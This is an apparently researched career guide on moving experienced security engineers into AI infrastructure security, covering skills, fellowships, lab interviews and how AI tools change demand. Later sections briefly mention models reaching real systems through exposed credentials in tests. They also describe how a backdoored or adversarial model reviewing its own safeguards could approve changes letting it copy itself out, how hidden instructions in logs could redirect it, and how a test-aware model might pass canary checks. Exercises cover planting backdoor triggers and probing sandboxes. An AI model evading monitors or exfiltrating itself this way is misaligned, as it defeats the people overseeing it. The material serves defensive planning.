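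The SL5 standard's restrictions on departing staff would add to these duties. These restrictions make sense as a defence against foreign recruiters, but they could keep the people who had the most sensitive access from advising the next SL5 project. A lab that adopts them could specify in advance which kinds of outside security work it will allow.

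## How an experienced security engineer moves into the field

Most engineers who could do this work already have good jobs, and they can prepare in the evenings before quitting. They need to list their skills, find a problem that needs those skills, choose an employer, learn some AI and apply. Several months into the new job, they have to decide whether the move has worked.

Two imaginary engineers serve as examples. One is a Polish citizen who has spent nine years at a cloud provider in Dublin, most recently designing how programs prove their identity to each other. The other is an American who has spent twelve years at an intelligence agency, looking for flaws in network equipment and planning intrusions.

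### Listing skills

Employers learn more about what engineers can do independently from a description of their decisions than from a list of tools and certificates. A useful description covers what the system was, what the engineer chose and what happened. The Dublin engineer might write that she replaced the permanent passwords of 4,000 services with credentials that expire within an hour, and that she had to persuade 60 teams to accept the change. A lab with too many permanent passwords will see that she has worked on the same problem.

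80,000 Hours names six specialities as especially valuable: national security, hardware security, cryptography, network security, red-teaming (attacking a system with permission) and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system, and how). It also values management and research experience, which engineers often leave off a technical CV. Management experience is useful because the field has many junior people to direct, and research experience because many of the methods don't exist yet.

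Anthropic advises candidates on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their CVs. The Dublin engineer can point to code her team has released. The American has nothing he can show, and his agency has to review his CV before he sends it. If the agency agrees first, he could look for flaws in public software in his spare time and report them.

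### Matching the skills to a problem

*Key problems in AI infrastructure*, a post for people considering this work, suggests backgrounds and small projects for each of the main problems. Some of them are:

| Problem | Useful experience | A small first project |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Auditing high-risk sites; securing data centres and AI hardware; writing standards | Map the steps by which a model could copy itself out of a lab at SL3 or SL4 |
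| Tampering with models | Securing sensitive development environments; training pipelines; insider risk | Attack the filters that labs use on training data |
| Misuse of stolen or freely available models | Chips, server hardware or firmware; data centre supply chains | Design an add-on that proves a safety filter was running when a model answered |
| Secure compute verification | Data centre hardware; AI workloads at a low level; intelligence work | Estimate what it would cost to hide a large amount of computing power |
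| Untrusted AI labour | Security architecture; protocol design; offensive research; mathematical proof of software | Rank the parts of a lab's infrastructure that most need such proof |
| Rogue deployments | Offensive security; global networks; emergency response | Draft a response plan modelled on NIST's guidance |

An engineer can test their interest by spending two or three weekends on one of these projects. This also produces a work sample, which several employers and fellowships ask for.

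In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver thinks people with the scarce skills can work on any of the shortlisted problems, but should choose which part of the system to work on based on their background. Someone with hardware experience, for example, would do better to develop protections for data centres than monitoring software for labs. By this rule, the Dublin engineer should look at access to model weights and permissions for AI workers, and the American should look for work testing other people's defences.

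Chaver also lists reasons not to enter the field. A superintelligent AI might get past any defence, in which case only alignment would help. Better security could also concentrate power among those who control the models, or provoke a rival into striking first. Chaver calls these views reasonable but still recommends the work. Engineers should consider whether they find these arguments convincing before they resign from their current jobs.

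### Choosing an employer

A team with several experienced security engineers is usually the safer place for a first job in the field, because they can correct a newcomer's mistakes about AI. A small non-profit may have no one who can do this, but it can still suit someone who has run their own research, and that person may be very useful there. 80,000 Hours notes that leaders in AI safety sometimes don't know that an idea of theirs already exists in ordinary cybersecurity.

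Candidates also need to find out whether the employer cares about security. An earlier career review by 80,000 Hours warned that many organisations have security teams mainly to comply with regulations, and that security staff often realise they are making little difference. Four questions can help:

- What did the security team last stop or delay, and who supported it?
- Who would review my designs, and what have they secured themselves?
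- Which of last year's security projects does somebody use today?
- Can I do this job with my citizenship, from a place where I am willing to live?

A manager may have to leave out the details, but one who can't think of a single example to answer the first question probably runs a team with little influence.

### Is AI knowledge the easy part?

80,000 Hours says that the AI knowledge an engineer needs is mostly conceptual and can be self-taught, whereas learning to look at a system as an attacker would takes time and practice. Anthropic says that about half of its technical staff had no previous experience of machine learning, which is some evidence that engineers can pick up the AI knowledge they need. But this figure covers all technical staff, not just security engineers, and it doesn't show how long those without experience took to become useful.

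Two courses from the same organisers also fit the claim. A four-week course in London in August 2025 taught the fundamentals of security to people who already knew machine learning, according to *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*. Another, in April 2026, taught AI security to people with at least five years of security experience and took seven days plus preparation, according to *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore*. The course lengths show only what the organisers expected, though, and the organisers haven't published how well either group did afterwards.

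The claim holds best for engineers who keep their speciality. An identity engineer who moves to a lab still works on identity, and has to learn only what is different about a lab. The claim is much weaker for engineers who also change speciality when they move, which happens most often with hardware. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* asks people who want to verify computing to have experience of AI workloads "at a low level", meaning how the calculations run on the chips. To design a sensor that can detect forbidden training, an engineer has to know what normal training looks like in a cluster's power use and network traffic. Books don't teach this well, and some of the patterns appear only in clusters far too large for an individual to rent. An engineer who has written firmware for ten years could probably learn it in months, but a web application engineer with the same experience would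 need to learn hardware first.

Training systems are another exception. If a model becomes less likely to refuse dangerous requests halfway through its training, an attacker may have poisoned the data, a researcher may have changed the mix of data, or a faulty chip may have corrupted some of the calculations. An engineer who has never followed a training run can't tell which explanation to check first. Poisoned data can also look ordinary. According to *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, public data from Twitter was enough to give a model a backdoor that removed its safeguards.

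Research posts also require more, because a few weeks of reading isn't enough to really understand how modern models work. But for most engineering posts at a lab, the advice from 80,000 Hours seems right, and experienced engineers who spend a year studying AI before they apply are probably wasting most of that year.

### What to learn

An engineer who can already program could do the following exercises in perhaps 60 to 100 hours, a rough estimate in line with the seven days and preparation that the Singapore bootcamp required. The exercises need only a small, freely available model and a rented server with a few accelerators.

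1. Download the model and look at its files. If it has 8 billion weights and stores each in 2 bytes, they take up 16 gigabytes.
2. Train the model a little further on new examples, stop the job halfway and restart it from a checkpoint. With a common training method, a full checkpoint needs about 12 bytes per weight, or 96 gigabytes here. Write down every account, storage location and network connection the job used.
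3. Set the model up to answer requests, and mark each place where its weights exist in readable form, including the accelerators' own memory.
4. Study a published flaw in the Nvidia software that lets containers use accelerators, and work out what an attacker could have reached. Then find out what attestation on such a machine proves and what it leaves out.
5. Plant a backdoor by adding examples that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. Ask a friend to find the phrase.
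6. Give an AI agent a task in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to contain it. Limit its permissions to what the task needs, and look for ways out.
7. Read RAND's report on model weights and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and write a page about one control that seems impractical.

The Dublin engineer should spend most of her time on the second and sixth exercises, because she will have to give identities to training jobs and AI agents, which are new to her. The American would learn most from the third and fourth, which cover machines he has probably never attacked. Both can use the last exercise in an interview.

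An experienced security engineer moving into the field doesn't need to derive the mathematics of training or design a new kind of model. OpenAI's *Interview guide* recommends two texts to candidates in general, the *Deep Learning* textbook and an introduction to reinforcement learning. The textbook dates from 2016, a year before researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It still covers the basics well, but a security engineer with a month to prepare should do the exercises first.

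### Applying directly or through a programme

An engineer can apply for jobs straight away or join one of several programmes. Few of the organisers publish what participants did next.

| Route | Time | Money | Places | Where people went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct application | Several weeks of interviews | A normal salary once hired | Depends on vacancies | No published success rates for security posts |
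| Heron fellowship | 4 months, remote, 8–30 hours a week | $1,000–$2,000 per completed stage | Not published | Not published |
| Anthropic Fellows, AI security | 4 months, 40 hours a week | $3,850 a week in the US | Not published for security; more than 200 fellows overall | More than 35% of all fellows joined Anthropic; no separate figure for security |
| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore | 7 days | Free, including accommodation but not travel | 10–12 | Not published |
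| 80,000 Hours advising | Usually one call | Free | 1,317 calls in 2024, from 9,444 applications | No figures for security |
| Transition grant | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan | No fixed number | Not published |

#### The Heron fellowship

Heron's programme best fits people who want to keep their job while they find out whether they like the field. Participants in the *Heron AI Security Fellowship* work in small teams with expert advisers on a research project. They need a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography but do not need experience with AI. The programme takes about 140 to 510 hours over four months. For that much time, the payments are small for an experienced engineer, although the programme also pays for conference travel and, according to *AI Security Fellowship*, provides computing power.

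Applicants to Apart Research's *Heron AI Security Fellowship* choose three projects, share a work sample if they can, and state whether they can legally work as a contractor where they live. They should also check their employment contract, since many technology companies restrict outside work or claim ownership of what their staff invent. The last advertised round closed around the start of 2026.

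Heron's partner, Apart Research, reports 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed publications and 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. These figures cover all of Apart's programmes, most of which are not about security, so they don't show how well Heron's fellows did.

#### The Anthropic Fellows programme

Anthropic's programme pays much better, about $65,000 over four months, but is full-time. Anthropic also provides mentors from its staff and around $15,000 a month for computing. It wants people fluent in Python and prefers those who have found software flaws or done other offensive security work. Applicants go through a reference check, technical tests, interviews and a research discussion.

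The outcomes of Anthropic's fellows programme are better documented than those of other programmes. According to Anthropic, more than 65% of fellows since early 2025 have published work from the programme and more than 35% have joined the company full-time. These figures include fellows working on subjects other than security, such as interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. They also don't show how much the programme helped, because Anthropic selects people it might want to hire, and some of them could have got a job there directly. Well over half of fellows may finish without a job at Anthropic, although the company says many go on to safety work elsewhere.

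The programme is also further from infrastructure security than its name suggests. Fellows mostly use outside resources, such as freely available models, so they may learn little about how Anthropic protects its own clusters. The security projects that Anthropic highlights include agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in blockchain programs and a method for quickly blocking new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Someone who wants to research attacks would learn a lot from such a project, but an engineer who wants to secure a lab's servers should apply for that job instead.

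#### Bootcamps and their cost

Participants in the week in Singapore had to pay for little besides a flight and take some holiday. To get a place, they had to pass an application review, a short exercise and a half-hour interview. The group had only 10 to 12 people, and the contacts they made may have been as useful as the lessons, because the field is small and people hear about jobs from each other.

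Experienced engineers should check who a bootcamp is for before they apply. The London course was for people fairly new to security. AI Security Forum's free *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security*, which lasts two to six weeks, also accepts people without a security background. A veteran would already know much of what such courses teach.

The foundation Good Ventures records a grant of $223,134 to the AI company Conjecture for a four-week AI security bootcamp with twenty participants. This almost certainly paid for the London course, which a Conjecture engineer created. The grant comes to about $11,200 per person, or $2,800 a week. The cost per additional security worker depends on results that the organisers haven't published. It would be about $56,000 if four of the twenty took up security work because of the course, and $223,134 if only one did. Recruitment agencies often charge 20%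 to 25% of the first year's salary, or $60,000 to $75,000 for someone who earns $300,000, but they only move people who already have the skills.

#### Advice and grants

Heron also advises security professionals individually, and Successif specialises in experienced people who want to move into AI risk work, according to *AMA*, a forum discussion with career advisers. 80,000 Hours covers many careers. In 2024 it held about one call for every seven applications, and people rated the calls 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness, according to its own review. The rating doesn't show whether they changed jobs. From 2023 to mid-2025 it also carried out 491 searches on behalf of employers and knew of 24 placements to which these had contributed, though it expects to hear about only some of its successes. Applying for a call takes little time, so it is worth doing while applying for jobs.

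*Career Development and Transition Funding* describes Coefficient Giving's transition grants, which are open to people at any career stage and can pay for study, certificates or time between jobs. One example it gives is a former senior machine-learning engineer who wants six months to study and explore careers in AI risk. Security engineers rarely need that long to learn the basics. A grant makes more sense for someone who has to leave a government job before doing any outside work, or who wants to build a prototype that no employer will pay for yet. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* lists $6,725,013 in such grants for 2022 to 2024 but does not report their results.

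For most experienced engineers, applying directly for jobs is the best way to start. Heron's fellowship is a good second choice for those who get no offers or aren't sure they want to leave their current job.

### Getting through a lab's interviews

OpenAI first reviews the candidate's CV, which usually takes a week, and then arranges calls with a recruiter or the hiring manager. Candidates then do one or more skills tests, such as programming with an interviewer or completing a project at home. The final stage is four to six hours of interviews with four to six people over one or two days, online by default. OpenAI aims to answer within a week after each main stage, so candidates can expect to wait about four weeks, plus the time needed to arrange the interviews.

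Engineers who have spent years reviewing other people's designs may find the programming tests hardest. OpenAI looks for high-quality code, good performance and thorough tests. Anthropic uses live coding tools and lets candidates look things up, but advises them to know the basic syntax well enough not to lose time. In Glassdoor's *Senior Security Engineer Interview* (2025), an anonymous candidate for a senior security post at Anthropic describes seven stages, including a timed exercise to build a simple file store and a live one to write a program that fetches web pages. Neither task has much to do with security, which suggests that candidates should practise ordinary programming, though one person's account is weak evidence.

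Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* lets candidates use AI to improve a CV they have drafted themselves and to prepare for interviews. They may not use it in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic says so.

Applying to Anthropic too early can delay an engineer's move by a year, a risk that 80,000 Hours doesn't mention. Anthropic gives rejected candidates no feedback and normally asks them to wait 12 months before reapplying, unless their skills or experience have changed materially. An engineer who hasn't written code for three years could fail the first test and never learn why. It is better to spend two or three weeks practising first, and to interview somewhere else before approaching the lab they most want to join.

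### A first job for the cloud identity engineer

The Dublin engineer's most sensible first role is on the identity or infrastructure security team of a frontier lab. She could begin by finding every account with permanent access to the weights and replacing that access with permissions that expire. Later she could work out what identity an AI agent should have when it acts for a researcher, and who is responsible if it starts another agent. She has already solved similar problems for programs, and her new colleagues could explain how researchers work.

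The engineer's biggest technical risk is a design so inconvenient that researchers bypass it, so she should watch them work before she changes anything.

Her citizenship is a harder problem. Anthropic's fellows need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and the company doesn't sponsor their visas, so she can't join that programme unless she gets a permit some other way. The company does sponsor visas for many permanent posts, but the usual American work visa, the H-1B, is allocated through an annual lottery. If she receives an offer in May, she may not be able to start until October of the following year. She could ask whether the company would employ her first in Dublin, or in London, where the visa process is usually quicker. Heron's fellowship is open to her in the meantime, because as an EU citizen she can work as a contractor in Ireland.

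She should also compare the offer with the shares she would lose by leaving, and ask for a start date in writing before she gives notice.

### A first job for the government offensive specialist

The American could join a lab's internal testing team, preferably one whose members also help fix what they find. A good first assignment would be to look for a path from an ordinary employee's laptop to the weights, without touching any customer's data. This would use his main skill, and the lab's engineers could tell him which of his assumptions about their systems are wrong. He would see more systems at a company that tests several labs, but he might never learn whether the labs acted on his reports.

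That is also his main risk inside a lab. He succeeded at the agency by getting in, but success in his new job means keeping the next person out, which depends on engineers who have other deadlines. Before he accepts, he could ask how many of the serious flaws from the last test are still open and who can order a team to fix them.

The Anthropic fellowship favours people with experience of finding flaws, which he has. But its fellows normally aim to publish a paper, and he may have to submit anything on a related subject to government reviewers first. If the review takes a few months, the fellowship could end before he can publish. He would do better to ask for a permanent post, or to agree on a subject with the reviewers before he starts.

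An engineer who has left classified work can restore his clearance most easily within about two years, so he should decide well before then whether he wants to return. He also needs to find out whether he likes working where most colleagues have never handled secrets they couldn't discuss casually at work.

### Judging the move after some months

An engineer can judge the move by writing down, before the first day, what should have happened after six months, and later comparing that with what did happen. Whether anyone has stolen a model is not a usable measure, because a theft might not become known for years and the absence of one proves little.

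At a lab, the engineer should by then be able to name at least one change in use that an attacker would notice. Colleagues should be asking for advice before they build something, rather than for approval the day before launch. A non-profit works more slowly, so it would be enough for a lab or government agency to have agreed to test the non-profit's design. If none of this has happened, the engineer should find out why before resigning, because different causes have different remedies.

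Some engineers have the ability but no one to learn from. 80,000 Hours warns that newcomers may get little management and have to set their own direction. A manager who knows AI but not security can't tell them when a design is wrong. These engineers can ask their employer to pay an outside expert to review their work once a month, which costs far less than losing an engineer. If the employer refuses, a larger security team would probably suit them better.

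Others do good work that nobody adopts. 80,000 Hours mentions this risk, and AI changes so fast that a defence may be out of date before it is ready. An engineer whose prototype doesn't fit a lab's systems can change the prototype. If the lab likes it but has no reason to pay for it, more engineering won't help, and the engineer might do more good by working on a standard or moving to another problem. Six months without an outside user is a warning sign, and two years without one is usually reason enough to stop.

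Relocation can cause a job change to fail even when the work is going well. Most of Anthropic's staff live in the San Francisco Bay Area, although some live further away and come in for one week a month. That arrangement may not suit someone who looks after hardware or answers alerts. The company helps with moving costs and can be flexible during the transition. An engineer with a family could use this time to find out, before selling their home, whether a partner can work in the Bay Area and whether the higher salary covers the rent.

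Nationality can limit an engineer's career. 80,000 Hours considers the United States the best place for this work, followed by Britain, and says that being able to get a security clearance keeps important options open. The Dublin engineer may do excellent work for three years and then find that the most interesting project, such as an SL5 data centre that the government helps to run, is open only to American citizens with a clearance. She can ask about such restrictions in her first interview, and favour problems whose results will be public, such as standards or open-source tools for attestation.

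## Doing the work with fewer engineers: AI tools and shared designs

The shortage of experienced security engineers may not last, which matters to anyone moving to another country for a security job at a lab. AI models can now break into test networks and find large numbers of software flaws, work that labs pay experienced engineers several hundred thousand dollars a year to do. Labs could also share designs, auditors and suppliers, so that each needs fewer engineers.

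### What a break-in costs

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one had no planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the architecture.

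In AISI's hardened cyber range, the models began with a connection to a fictional company's network but no account on it, and had to take control of the part used for research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

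Anthropic offers $320,000 to $405,000 a year for someone to carry out authorized attacks on its hardware. That is roughly $160 to $200 an hour, so the $168 spent on computing for the AI's attack would pay for about an hour of this person's time. A lab could repeat the AI's attack every night for a year for about $61,000 in computing. The full cost would be higher, because someone still has to set up the test, make sure the model can't reach real systems, and deal with what it finds.

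The test was also easier than stealing a model from a real lab. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The machines ran automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to alerts, and an on-call engineer would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical run. A router configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra could steal a well-guarded model, but good evidence that part of an offensive tester's work has become very cheap. The router mistake also strengthens the case for such testing, since specialists from three organisations had worked on the network and it still contained an error the models could use.

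AI models still fail at many harder problems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges built on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but failed at the other 62%.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has let organisations that maintain important software use the model Claude Mythos Preview to search that software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, and that several were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

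The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a later Anthropic figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher.

People still have to check the results. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security specialists, mostly from outside firms, then checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were serious. Staff who relied on the model's rating would have wrongly treated more than a third of the reports as urgent.

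Fixing the flaws takes even longer. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported in their open-source software, and some had asked the company to slow down. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

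The gap has since widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of open-source flaws. In the two months to November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and the list probably misses some fixes because maintainers can patch a flaw without announcing it. But when Anthropic (2026) announced a new programme for defenders, it wrote that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

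Anthropic normally had people check a finding before reporting it, but by late May it had also sent 1,129 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October the company began a regular service that sends unchecked reports to projects that sign up. This saves Anthropic's reviewers time but gives the maintainers more to do. Curl, a widely used download tool, published 34 such reports. VulnCheck found that curl's maintainers had decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor ones and had yet to assess nine.

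A lab can patch its own code faster than open-source code. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was fast largely because the customers were fixing their own software and didn't have to wait for volunteers. But labs also depend on many open-source components, and for those they have to wait for a patch or write and maintain their own.

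Most of these figures count flaws, not staff time saved. Suppose an engineer doing a security review spends 40 hours finding flaws and 60 hours confirming them, agreeing on fixes and deploying them. If AI makes the finding ten times faster, the review takes 64 hours instead of 100, and the same team can do about 56% more reviews. If the AI also finds ten times as many flaws, and each still takes as long to handle, the 60 hours become 600. The lab then needs more engineers, better tools for the later steps, or someone with the experience to decide which flaws can wait.

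### Why defenders automate less than attackers

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* says defenders can use AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate attacks, and respond to them. Labs have started on all three. Anthropic has promised to scan every open-source package it adopts, and wants its insider-risk investigators to work with Claude. OpenAI's monitoring can pause worrying activity automatically.

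The NCSC's Dave Chismon nevertheless thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers do. Martin (2026) summarises the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's tool either gets in or doesn't, so an AI system can try, see the result and try again. A defender rarely gets such a clear signal, because a quiet month may mean the defence worked or that nobody attacked. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a bad firewall rule can stop the defender's own business. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

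Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for analysts. In its framework, the NCSC judges an automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. At the imaginary lab, an AI agent that withdraws one researcher's temporary access does well by these criteria, since it affects one person and a colleague can restore the access in a minute. An agent that installs new firmware on every server does badly on nearly all of them. Pausing a training run falls in between, because it is expensive but the lab can restart the run from a checkpoint.

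However, intruders now spread so quickly that a person may be too slow to approve each response. The lab can instead decide in advance which actions software may take alone. It needs an experienced engineer to make those decisions, but the engineer can make them during working hours rather than in the middle of the night. Engineers from hyperscalers have practice in making such decisions.

### How far AI can do each job

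Most of the eleven jobs in the imaginary lab's plan contain some tasks that suit AI and others that don't. Judged by the NCSC's criteria and the results so far, the work might divide like this:

| Task | What AI can do | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Searching code for flaws | Most of it | Choose what to search first |
| Summarising threat reports and sorting routine alerts | Most of it | Check samples and handle the unusual cases |
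| Listing accounts and software components | Most of it | Decide which ones the lab can remove |
| Confirming flaws and writing patches | Speed it up | Approve changes to live systems |
| Attacking the lab's defences with permission | Speed it up | Set the limits of the test and rank the results |
| Investigating an incident | Speed it up | Decide when to shut the intruder out |
| Setting trust boundaries | Map who and what has access now | Decide which people, programs and suppliers to trust |
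| Vetting staff | Compare documents and search records | Interview people and make decisions about their jobs |
| Physical security | Watch cameras and door records | Inspect rooms, escort visitors and stop intruders |
| Negotiating with researchers | Estimate how much a control would slow them down | Find a compromise and refuse requests |
| Accepting risk | List the options and their likely costs | Choose one and answer for the result |

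AI tools could take over the first three tasks soonest, because mistakes in them are mostly easy to find and undo. The last five may still need a person even if models improve, because the board needs to be able to hold someone responsible. A model may give excellent advice about whether to rent machines from a provider with a weak security record, but if the provider then loses the weights, the board can't dismiss the model or bring it before a court.

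Negotiation depends on authority too. A head of research may accept a refusal from an experienced engineer who has the chief executive's support, but could keep rephrasing a request to an AI agent until it complied. Vetting depends on trust between people, because a researcher under pressure from abroad is more likely to confide in a colleague than in a chatbot.

### Whether AI lowers or raises demand

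Optimists argue that AI multiplies what each senior engineer can do. Someone who used to direct four juniors could direct dozens of AI agents that search code and test defences overnight. That would ease the shortage of experienced people that Chaver describes. A non-profit with six employees might gain even more than a lab, since it probably couldn't afford to hire someone to attack its systems full-time.

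The labs can test with their own models without asking anyone, but how much a small organisation gains from AI depends on its access. Anthropic blocks much hacking work in its models unless it has vetted the user, and offers three levels of access. The Hacker News reports results for 50 hacking tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. Without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With approval for defensive work, they still blocked 46. With approval for authorised attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. A small organisation that plans to replace a tester with AI should therefore apply for access before it settles its budget.

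The opposite argument is that AI creates security work faster than it completes it. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited only known weaknesses, so much of the extra work for defenders is doing familiar tasks sooner, which AI can help with.

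Labs also produce more code than before, because AI writes it. The Hacker News quotes an estimate that about 44% of AI coding tasks introduced something risky, and adds that AI-written patches can create new security problems. Even if AI code improves, the total number of flaws may still rise. A lab that writes three times as much code with half as many flaws per line ends up with 50% more flaws.

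Anthropic's own behaviour is some of the best evidence on whether AI can already replace experienced security staff. The company had Mythos before anyone else and could use it without paying a supplier or applying for access. It still reassigned 150 product engineers in April, kept hiring counterintelligence staff and delayed a training run in November partly for security reasons. This supports the argument that demand for experienced staff is rising, at least for now. It is a poor guide to 2028 because models are improving quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, but its successors passed every run they completed.

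AI may also change which people are scarce. A guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI argues that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people still contribute, such as niche skills, operations that combine computers with physical equipment, and insider threats. At a lab, these would include hardware security, facilities and counterintelligence. Engineers who mainly find common flaws in web applications have more reason to worry than those who can design a data centre or interview a frightened employee.

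AI is comparatively good at sorting alerts, reviewing accounts and gathering evidence for auditors, but junior staff also gain experience by doing these tasks. A lab that gives all of them to AI saves on salaries now but may have nobody to promote in eight years, which would worsen the shortage of mid-career engineers. It could instead ask juniors to judge a sample of alerts before they see the AI's answers, then have a senior engineer go through the differences with them. This takes some time, but the lab also learns how often the AI is wrong.

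### Using a model to guard itself

A lab's best AI security tool is often the model it most needs to protect. Suppose the imaginary lab uses its new model to review every change to the code that guards the model's own weights. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in the model, the attacker has also corrupted the reviewer. If the model works against the lab, it can approve a change that lets it copy itself out of the lab. In either case, the code guarding the weights and the review of that code can fail together, although the lab thought they were separate defences.

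These worries are plausible. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A model that does this in a test might also do it when working as a guard, where it usually has far more access because it needs to read logs, code and perhaps employees' messages to investigate alerts. An outsider could also hide instructions in a file or log entry, hoping the model will follow them.

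The lab also needs a plan for working without the tool. If it suspects the model during an incident, it will want to switch the model off, and the people on call will have to investigate without it. They will be slow if they haven't read a log unaided for two years.

Adding a second AI model as a reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each model misses 10% of dangerous changes, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous changes will get past both. If the second model is a copy of the first, the full 10% may still get through. A model from another company is more likely to make different mistakes, but then the lab has to either give a competitor's product access to the code that protects its model weights or run that product on isolated machines.

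It is safer to let the model find problems without giving it the power to remove protections. It could flag a suspicious change, while a person approves the code and fixed rules in hardware limit how much data can leave the cluster, whatever the model recommends. The lab can also plant harmless flaws occasionally to check whether the model reports them, although a model that recognises the test might behave better than usual. Designing these controls and tests takes people who distrust the model and understand it well, so using AI this way creates some work for senior engineers as well as saving some.

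### One design, auditor or supplier for several labs

Labs can also save labour by sharing designs. Suppose five labs each need six engineers for two years to design a secure training cluster, which comes to 60 engineer-years. A shared design might take 20 engineer-years, more than the 12 for a single lab because it has to suit several customers, and each lab might need another three to adapt it. The total would be 35 engineer-years, and most of the 25 saved would be experienced engineers' time. This saving is the attraction of efforts such as the SL5 Task Force.

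Sharing saves less work in daily operations, because each lab still needs its own people to answer alerts, manage access and resolve disagreements with researchers. Hardware design, offensive testing and supplier vetting are easier to share, and they depend on some of the scarcest specialists. Sharing might also prevent some duplicated work. VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 of Anthropic's findings in open-source software that maintainers or others had already marked as duplicates.

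Some security work is already shared. When Amazon improves the design of its servers, all the labs that rent them benefit. When Glasswing's scans lead to a patch in open-source software, everyone who installs the patch is safer. Testing is partly shared too. Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra through a benchmark called CyScenarioBench, and Anthropic used the same benchmark for its figures on Claude Opus 5.5.

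An auditor that works for several labs doesn't have to relearn the basics for each one, and can tell one lab when the others have already fixed a weakness. Six companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and a few teams that each serve several companies may be the only practical way to start. But such an auditor holds information about the weaknesses of several labs, which makes its own network a very attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. It will also probably overlook the same problems at every lab it audits.

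A shared product carries the same danger. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw could have let criminals make a fake bank website look genuine, but the maintainers have since fixed it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved. If five labs install the same device at the edge of their clusters, one bad update could expose or stop all of them on the same day.

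Whether this outweighs the benefits depends partly on what the labs fear most. Suppose each lab's own design gives an attacker a 10% chance of success in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one lab loses its weights is then about 41%, and the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. Suppose instead that the labs share a design, which better engineers have had more time to check, and that it has a 4% chance of a flaw that lets an attacker into all five labs at once. The shared design lowers the chance of any theft to 4%, but it also raises the chance that all five labs lose their weights to 4%.

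If the models are similar, a thief needs only one of them, so the shared design is much better against theft. It is worse against sabotage, because a country could lose all its leading models at once. Attackers would also spend more on breaking a design that protects five labs than one that protects a single lab, so the 4% might rise.

Labs can keep most of the savings and reduce the danger by sharing some layers and choosing others separately. RAND asks for four independent layers at SL4. For example, five labs could share the design of the attested servers and the building but use different systems for logins and for limits on outgoing data. They could install updates on different days, so that a faulty one reaches a single lab first. Each lab would also need at least one engineer who understands the shared design well enough to reject an update or switch the product off, even if the supplier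 says nothing is wrong.
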